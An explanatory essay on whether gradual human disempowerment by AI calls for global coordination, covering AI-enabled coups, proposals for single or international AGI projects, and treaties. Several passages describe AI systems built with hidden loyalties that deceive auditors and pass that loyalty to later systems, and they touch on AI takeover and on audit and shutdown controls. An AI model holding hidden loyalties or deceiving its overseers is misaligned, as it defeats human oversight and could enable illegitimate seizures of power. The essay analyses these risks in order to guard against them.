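# Should Gradual Disempowerment Be Countered by Centralized Global Coordination?

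## How people could lose influence gradually, and why coordination is proposed

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in running them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI mostly dealt with sudden events, such as an AI system turning on its operators or a terrorist using one to build a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route that does not require any person or machine to set out to take power. Companies, governments and individuals hand over work and judgment to AI piece by piece, for reasons that make sense locally, until people can no longer steer the institutions that feed and govern them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

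Competition drives much of this loss of influence. A firm or country that keeps people in charge where AI would do better loses ground to rivals that do not, and its restraint may achieve nothing if it acts alone. This is why there is interest in agreements between states. Such agreements also cause alarm, because whoever enforces a worldwide limit on AI would hold a great deal of power.

Much of the dispute involves three terms that people easily confuse. Coordination means that actors bind themselves to common limits, which need not give any of them command over the others. Centralization means moving the development or control of AI into one organization or authority. Power concentration means that a few people hold power that others can no longer check. Two governments that sign a treaty are coordinating without centralizing anything, whereas creating a single world laboratory for AI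 would be centralization. Power could become concentrated under either arrangement, or under neither, through ordinary market competition.

### Why institutions serve people, and what AI changes

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with terrible exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more to these systems' less visible dependence on human labor and thinking. A system that ruins its people eventually fails because it needs them. Nobody has seen a society without this safeguard, so its importance is hard to judge.

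The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and payments for labor have stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn wages by producing, and their spending directs what others produce. If AI did the producing instead, people would lose their wages and, with them, the spending power that steers the economy, unless redistribution or ownership of capital made up for it. The harm could begin well before AI works alone, if human-AI teams win on efficiency but produce work that reflects human values less well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that workers will face competition from such teams first.

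The argument is vaguest about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

The state is the clearest case, because one can list what governments need people for.

A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them, protect their property and bargain with them. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, the University of Toronto computer scientist Duvenaud repeated an account he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began schooling its population in the 1700s because musket armies needed educated men. In this account, the elites disliked the idea but gave way because the armies won.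 Duvenaud takes this as some evidence that the same pressure could work in reverse once educated citizens add nothing to a country's strength.

Rentier states, which draw their income from rents such as oil revenue, offer a partial preview. Kulveit and colleagues argue that their governments can act more independently of citizens, because people who pay no tax engage less with politics and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. *Position* (2026), a case for a "token tax" on AI, extends the comparison to a government that lives on taxes from AI capital. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for the two Gulf states, and irrelevant, because the comparison concerns political influence, which Saudi citizens lack. Duvenaud describes a privileged class in Saudi Arabia with make-work jobs and very little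 room for political maneuver. He contrasts it with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil wealth. Norway shows that citizens can keep their influence in a state with large rents if good institutions come first. But it is a weak test of what would happen with AI, because Norway still needs its people to work, and every oil state still needs people to guard and administer it.

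Governments stay in power through police, intelligence services and armies, whose members can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it gathered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how this could happen without any plot, as commanders choose systems that are faster and possibly cheaper than human operators. The paper treats preserving human authority, even in an adversary's army, as a matter for arms control.

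Finally, people could lose influence if AI systems replaced officials and judges. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, and citizens can question, shame or persuade them. AI systems might apply rules more consistently and with less petty corruption. They would also appeal to rulers partly because they would not build a power base of their own or object on grounds of conscience. Elections could go on as before while politicians relied on AI to work out what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

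These changes affect one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, which brings friendlier laws and attitudes, and then more automation. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that people who hear the argument keep shifting the hard part of the problem to another system. They answer that the state will redistribute if workers lose economic power, and that democratic culture will hold the state in check if it needs its citizens less. He wrote that each answer is reasonable on its own, but that all of them rely on systems that are becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

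### Two states and a penalty

An example with made-up numbers shows why one country's restraint may not help. Two rival states each choose whether to limit how far AI replaces people or to automate freely. The table lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by restraining. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by restraining. Either way, A gets 1 more by automating. B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

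Now suppose any state that automates incurs a penalty *p*. If the other state holds back, automating yields 4 − *p* and restraint yields 3. If the other state automates, the payoffs are 2 − *p* and 1. Restraint is therefore the better choice in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. At *p* = 1.5, for example, automating yields 2.5 rather than 3 in the first case and 0.5 rather than 1 in the second. If both states believe the penalty will be enforced, neither automates and neither is penalized.

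The political dispute is over who may impose that penalty. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders. In the example, a world government would impose the penalty on the states, while under multilateral coordination the states would impose it on each other. A strong advantage for defenders would change the table by reducing both the gain from automating alone and the loss from being the only one to hold back.

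States that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes punish each other for cheating without a central authority. Suppose each of two states holds back from automating until it catches the other doing it, then automates permanently. A state that cheats gets a payoff of 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the cheating stays hidden for four rounds, that threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.84, so slow detection can break an agreement that both sides would like to keep. The arrangement also fails if a one-round lead is enough to decide the contest permanently.

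A further difficulty is that rivalry with other states is only one of the reasons the paper gives for governments adopting AI. The others, cheaper administration and tighter control, don't depend on what other states do, so ending the race between states would leave them in place. Suppose automation also gives each ruler a private benefit worth 1.5 in the table. If both automate, each then gets 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither has any reason to want the treaty.

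### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Their proposals are more modest than the size of the danger might suggest. They want to measure human influence better, for instance by tracking AI's role in courts and security forces, or its share of the economy separately from labor and capital. To limit AI's influence, they suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms that favor human agency. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that speak for individuals, and forecasting tools.

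Kulveit and colleagues argue that limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and that the more benefits a limit takes away, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have lost the most influence. Success will therefore depend on international coordination, though even then they expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps until there is a more lasting solution. They do not say what body should coordinate, and they do not propose a world government. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

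They are also wary of relying on the state as a remedy. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. In the paper's terms, this shifts the burden from the economy to the state, just when the state has its own reasons to become less responsive to its citizens. The passage concerns national redistribution, but the same worry applies to any international authority strong enough to enforce limits on AI, since it might need the world's people even less.

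### Two authors weigh the dangers

Duvenaud compares people in an AI-run economy to a monkey whose jungle borders a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the forest, but without one, some neighbor will eventually want the last patch of trees. He therefore thinks, reluctantly, that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. He told 80,000 Hours that this is "also very scary", because a mistake could lock everyone into a bad result. He describes two extremes, a totalitarian world government and unfettered competition, and observes that history has mostly fallen between them, with empires that grow and then break up.

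He also estimates a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values. This figure includes sudden takeovers as well as gradual loss. In the future he finds most likely, gradual disempowerment goes some way before something faster completes the process. He gives a 5–10% probability to a stable hegemon that gets values mostly wrong. By these estimates, competition is a much greater danger than such a hegemon, which would favor a good deal of coordination.

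But the numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Duvenaud said that he has "very weak intuitions" about whether competition or a single power wins in the end, and that nobody should take his answer very seriously. Wiblin had the opposite intuition, that a takeover by one group or a negotiated division of resources was more likely than endless competition. The dangers covered by the two estimates also overlap. Duvenaud expects governments to control their citizens' AI too much, and later in the conversation he seemed to give that as a reason for his high doom figure. A national government that tightens control because it fears its rivals is an example of both dangers.

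He holds a firm view about timing. People have influence now but poor means of coordinating. AI will probably improve those means while human influence shrinks, and the question for him is which happens first. He favors developing better coordination tools sooner, though he cautions that AI systems may find them easier to use than people do.

Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, now runs Evitable, an organization that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field). In interviews that Mattila published in 2026 as *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he described the competitive pressure as "adopt or die" and set out three options for governments. They can let AI spread and hope that the competing incentives balance out. They can try to keep humans involved in every important decision, which he thinks would require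 monitoring what everyone does with any computer, because people can run AI software at home. He says this would concentrate power dangerously and probably fail anyway. Or they can get rid of advanced AI and the means of making it: the giant data centers, the recent chips and the advanced methods for manufacturing them. He prefers this last option, and would use the time gained to work out the technical and social questions.

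Krueger argues that the coercion could be limited because a small number of firms make and house the most advanced chips, so a government could control those firms and leave ordinary computers alone. Mattila objected that such controls would still give governments extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise. This objection still partly applies to Krueger's plan because, by his own account, states would need to be able to trust that others were not secretly building superintelligence, and someone would have to verify this.

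### Objections

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied AI-enabled coups, accepts much of the mechanism but disputes that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he agrees that governments may stop serving citizens whose labor has no value. He does not see why the people at the top would lose power as well, provided that AI systems do what their operators intend. Only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which can lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI remains under technical control is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The estimate comes from notes that he calls very rough, written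 after he had spent a couple of days with the paper.

Kulveit had already answered part of this in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. He argued that the most capable AI will probably not represent any individual faithfully, because a powerful company or government will have made it, and weaker AI will by then have changed those institutions' goals. He added that gradual disempowerment itself raises the risk of coups. Duvenaud replies that it matters little whether a human or a machine is in charge, because a human dictator who did not need human citizens would frighten him just as much.

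The two endings may feel alike to most people, but they call for different remedies. If nobody is in control, the world lacks an enforcer, whereas if a few people are in control, they may capture any new enforcement body. The small number of actors that makes Davidson hopeful about coordination also makes power concentration likely. His doubts ease when he tries to build the strongest version of the argument. He finds that version, with about 20 frontier AI companies, several geopolitical blocs and slightly untrustworthy AI, more convincing than he expected. Power concentration does not require a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual processes could also leave a small elite in de facto control of the world's political and economic decisions.

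A more serious objection is that people might not put up with any of this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse and that the society they describe slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to set off mobilization, backlash and perhaps major conflict, with different political systems going different ways. The paper does devote far more space to pressures than to resistance, but how much this weakens its case depends on when the resistance comes. Duvenaud pointed to the Canadian truckers who blocked the capital during the COVID-19 pandemic, and said that in an automated economy nobody would have a big truck to park. Opposition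 is most likely to work while people can still withhold something that matters, so the objection supports acting early but does not show that the danger is small.

The remaining objection challenges the premise that competition wears down welfare. At a 2025 workshop on society after artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do), the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented research conducted with Dafoe on how technological rivalry can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI responded with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread over time. In the model, citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

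The table above also has two states and ends badly, but it doesn't refute Patell because it describes a single choice with fixed payoffs. A six-minute talk about a model doesn't settle how real governments would behave, either. Two is at least a serious guess at the number of competing states, since Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the race as a contest between the United States and China. Wiblin raised a related doubt with Duvenaud, that rivalry between countries may be too weak to force a prime minister to strip citizens of their political freedom. If Patell's result holds up, it weakens the case for a worldwide enforcer. It also suggests that ordinary people would be safer in a world with very few powers than in one with many, which is awkward for anyone who mainly fears that too few people will end up in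 charge.

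## How centralized AI development could let a few people seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a very small group, or even one person, could illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the risk would be significantly higher if a single project developed all the most advanced AI.

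Coups have always needed cooperation, including from people who dislike them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explained this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other or end up on the losing side, so they go along with whoever their colleagues seem to support. The plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished by capturing the radio station, announcing that the generals are with them, and counting on nobody to object. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest cannot find out what their colleagues think. Elected leaders can also seize power from within by removing the checks on their office one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, but they need officials and supporters to help them.

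American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with it. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and everyone else would remove both obstacles. Gradual disempowerment would remove them over years, after which a small group could seize power quickly.

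### Three risk factors

The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Davidson told Filan that current US law might well allow the military to field robots that obey the president as commander in chief. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. Davidson thinks a leader could seize power with the loyalty of only a tenth of the robots, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

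An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its institution while actually working for one person. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company most likely to create such a system. The danger grows once AI does most of the work of building AI, because few people would be watching and one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to the next. In 2025, however, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this with a prominent system without being noticed.

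Davidson saw further obstacles to a company coup. Somebody might discover the loyalty years later with a better test. A real automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, which contractors and the military would check for flaws. Filan added that an executive who had taught an AI to deceive everyone else might worry that it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson was not convinced that this worry would deter executives. He agreed that a president's task would be technically easier, since a president can openly demand loyal AI and call it legitimate.

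The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could help a small group with political strategy, weapons design or hacking. If everyone had these capabilities, people could keep each other in check. But by April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led on a difficult science test called GPQA Diamond. Rising costs could leave even fewer companies in the lead, as could a government that merged them. Inside each company, staff might also lose access to dangerous capabilities for good safety reasons, while a chief executive, or a president citing national security, kept it.

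Each of these dangers makes the others worse. AI staff openly loyal to a chief executive would not object to building hidden loyalties into later systems. A head of state with sole use of the best AI could get its advice on winning acceptance for a loyal robot army. And AI with a hidden loyalty could secretly give one person better help than it gave anyone else, so that only that person had access to its full abilities.

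When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the US, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up" and gave no time frame. He reasoned that a company coup would need an executive willing to do something egregious and a technically workable plan. He gave each about a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%. He then remembered that a head of state could also stage a coup, and wondered whether his answer should be higher. If that route also had a 16% chance, and the two were independent, the total would be about 29%. Davidson gives similar odds to a takeover by AI itself, so his estimate mainly shows that he takes the two risks about equally seriously. He thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at greater risk of a coup.

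### The case for one project

Some people want to centralize AI development anyway. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project so that the US would win the race to AGI. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would have countries pool their resources in a joint laboratory, like the European center for particle physics. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023. To end the race, they proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

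Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the main arguments for a single project. Companies that fear their competitors may neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitors. If pooling chips gave it a longer lead over China, it could pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable. With the government's help, it could spend more on security than any one company can, and thieves would have fewer places to attack. A simpler argument is that each additional project is another chance for someone to build AI that nobody can control.

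Most of these benefits are less certain than they look. China might centralize its own development in response, so the American lead might not grow. If politicians had promoted the project as a way to beat China, it would be hard to pause even with a long lead. Spies would have more reason to attack it. The government could also get some of the same benefits by regulating several companies and helping to protect them. Competition helps safety in some ways, because companies scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

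A single centralized AI project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best AI widely. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could, because a president has limited attention to divide among them.

The coup report also argues that a single project would be hard to audit. If the project supplied AI to the whole government and army, outside auditors would know far less than the project about how to create or detect hidden loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the AI doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. No other developer would have a comparable AI to check it, and any flaw would affect every institution that used the system. Davidson thinks even two separate companies would remove much of this danger. Their systems could audit each other,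 and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down.

A central project might also concentrate power without a coup. In a hypothetical scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the US merges its AI projects under a council of officials and laboratory executives. One company gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, its executives steer the council by controlling what the other members see. Dividing seats among several parties would not be enough to keep power shared if they all depended on the same supplier for information.

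Forethought's best guess in its 2024 note was that centralization is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though the note calls this very uncertain. It says the number of projects matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement. The note also puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate might reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in return for a real slowdown. But that person would still need a reason to think that a single Western project would slow down, and the commission proposed a program that would race.

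The 2025 coup report advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build safeguards against coups into any central project they create. It also recommends international cooperation on AI development. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could probably reduce the risk of a coup compared with the situation at the time, when there were few constraints on AI companies or on a president who made demands of them. He thought several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

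### Sharing control between countries or shareholders

An international project might keep the benefits of centralization without giving one government control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat, the organization that built a global satellite communications network in the 1960s, as a model for such a project. The US began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of some allies. When the members replaced their interim agreement in 1973, they capped the US share at 40%.

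William MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The US would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. MacAskill suggests nine founders, so the US would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Those eight would hold only 15% of the votes between them and could not outvote the US even if every other member joined them.

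Votes would mean little if the US could take over the computers, so half of the data centers would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could turn the centers off. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock the whole model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill includes this last safeguard only "if technically feasible". Without it, the other founders' protection would depend largely on whether the switches still worked after the US had decided to ignore its partners.

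This is still centralization, because members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. How far it concentrates technical control depends on whether the project hires one company or several, which MacAskill leaves open. With only one contractor, the auditing problem would return. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was wary of putting all development into one institution and preferred an international body that contracted with competing developers.

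Intelsat's history is also less reassuring than it first appears. The US expected to lose some influence when the interim agreement ended, and accepted the loss. MacAskill's draft treaty likewise postpones the permanent arrangements, until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the leading country might need its partners much less. He only tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option, partly because it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. Forethought published his design in January 2026 as part of *The International AGI Project Series*, and describes most of the series as part of a line of research it does not plan to pursue further.

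In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model closer to existing arrangements. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world, and the host government would promise not to nationalize the companies. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any new body for governing AGI, and that rivals who own part of a company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. When he wrote, no international organization ran a frontier AGI project, and no national government was publicly known to run one.

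He argues that an American national project would be unfair because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He calculates that the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96 under a national project, even if all Americans had equal stakes, and perhaps 0.90–0.92 under global share ownership. Both are extremely unequal, and we can infer little from the comparison about who would control the AI.

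Control could be much more concentrated than profit. Bostrom's illustrative company has ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. Even then, shareholders could not easily detect a hidden loyalty that an executive had built into the company's AI. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, governments could help the company by restricting its competitors' access to chips, which would recreate many of the dangers of a national project.

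### Safeguards and two tests in 2026

Forethought's coup report recommends dividing command over military AI so that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. Command could be split among many officers, or large operations could need approval from several officials, with a court able to block unlawful orders. Militaries would buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that no single developer could compromise them all. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee any central project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes spreading data centers and the chip supply across democratic countries for the same purpose.

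The coup report also recommends that AI obey the law even when a leader orders otherwise. Filan objected that this could make countries too stable, since the US began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that even a careful version might lock in too much, and said he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking has done good. Automated armies and governments would need a rule for constitutional crises, and people would have to choose it before they knew what the crisis was about.

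Sharing access is harder when the AI is dangerous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted their strongest models could ever be safe to release. More than two dozen sources described internal models far more capable than the public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to limited groups, or stop training stronger models.

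Keeping the models internal could reduce the danger from criminals and careless users, but it would also create the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They propose supervised access to dangerous models for several outside groups, including auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. This would help with the danger of a coup but do less for staff who worry that nobody can control the models even in internal tests. Stopping training would address that worry and keep the gap between the companies and everyone else from growing, although the companies would still have the models they had built.

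The coup report also recommends contracts that limit how governments may use AI, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this safeguard. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

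The ruling suggests that contract terms are a weak restraint on a determined government, since the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and penalize the company for insisting on them. But in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The coup report also partly supports the government's concern, because a company that can change how military AI behaves could give it hidden loyalties.

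The dispute also shows that two of the safeguards can conflict. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also lets the government turn to whichever company asks for the fewest limits. Davidson had anticipated this, telling AXRP that a few competing companies could be in a weak position to negotiate with a president who wanted AI without guardrails. A law that applied to every supplier and to the Pentagon would not have this weakness, though a president with enough support in Congress could have it repealed.

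## Treaties, global policing and deterrence

Safeguards inside one country do little about competition between countries. Assadi describes three ways to stop that competition: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defenders. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their numbers grew and they won the fights over territory.

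A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but do harm. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi borrowed an example of coordination without a government from the economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots and moved over one spot each day. Assadi pointed out that these rules were easy to enforce because a fisher would object at once if he found someone else in his spot. His example of defensive advantage was the Andaman Islanders, who could continue hunting and gathering because no farmers could reach them.

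Assadi argues that without a world government, strong coordination or a lasting defensive advantage, competition will determine the future. The chance of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the product of the probabilities that each of the three is missing, with each probability estimated on the assumption that the earlier remedies have failed. Someone who gives a 70% chance to there being no world government, 60% to no strong coordination and 70% to no lasting defensive advantage has to accept at least a 29% chance of an evolutionary future.

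Assadi doesn't conclude that we should build a world government, because it would raise the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would have no outside world to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces the fear of tyranny back to Kant and cites Kenneth Waltz's warning that resistance to such a government might lead to endless civil wars. If AI can do the work of soldiers and police, the stagnant tyranny Caplan describes seems the greater danger, since a rebellion would be much less likely to succeed. Assadi suggests in a footnote that multilateral coordination may be more promising.

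But states find it hard to make binding promises. The US might like its rivals to know what its nuclear weapons can do, but inspectors who could confirm this might also learn where the weapons are. A country that gains strength from a deal can come back with new demands, and no court will stop it. Assadi told Hear This Idea that inspectors as widely trusted as the Red Cross would help, as would deposits that a state loses if it cheats. He is more cautious about technology that would enforce a deal automatically. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to check whether a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons but secretly accepted fakes. Their goal was to hide the trick from expert judges who read the code.

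### Bostrom's urn and the surveillance of everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even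 if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He uses imaginary cases to show how a world could be vulnerable. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could bring civilization down (Type 1). If whoever struck first in a nuclear war came away almost unharmed, frightened states would have a strong incentive to strike first (Type 2a). If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the ordinary emissions of many people could add up to a catastrophe (Type 2b). A physics experiment might destroy the planet through bad luck (Type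 0).

Policing inside each state could stop the bomb-makers, and global governance could restrain the states and make them all limit emissions. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon." Everyone wears a "freedom tag," a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can question the wearer or send police. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, Bostrom writes, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of what the system would have cost in 2019.

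National governments would run the system, and some global power would make reluctant states join. Bostrom notes that the hypothesis allows that power to be one dominant country imposing its will on everyone else. To prevent abuse, he suggests that the system should work only with the permission of several independent parties and show officials only what they need to see. These safeguards would be much weaker if all the parties relied on AI from the same developer, because that AI might have hidden loyalties.

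Because nobody could build such a surveillance system overnight, Bostrom considers having one ready but mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. But he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance."

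Gradual disempowerment looks a lot like Bostrom's climate case, though his paper predates the term and doesn't make the comparison. Each firm or ministry that replaces people with AI has a good reason to do so, and each does a little harm. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half of humanity into an action that would ruin civilization if that many people took it. Many firms could expect to save far more than that by automating.

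Gradual disempowerment would not meet Bostrom's main definition of devastation if people lost their influence while the economy boomed and nobody died, though he mentions a version of the vulnerable world hypothesis that also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He comes closer to the subject in a note about rulers with AI police and robot workers, who could kill much of their population without causing a revolt or wrecking the economy. He adds that they would also have less reason to, because they would be secure and rich.

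If the comparison holds, it weakens the case for the panopticon. Bostrom says that when many small harms add up slowly, governments can usually punish offenders afterward and tolerate a few who escape. They lack a way to get every state to adopt the rules. Gradual disempowerment would then call for a treaty on automation, while a worldwide system of AI surveillance would worsen disempowerment by further reducing rulers' need for people.

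### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would not need a world government. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that developers will learn how to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their treaty would stop progress toward it, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

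It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections, and monitors would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices might do some of this work by showing whether a chip was training a new model or only running an existing one.

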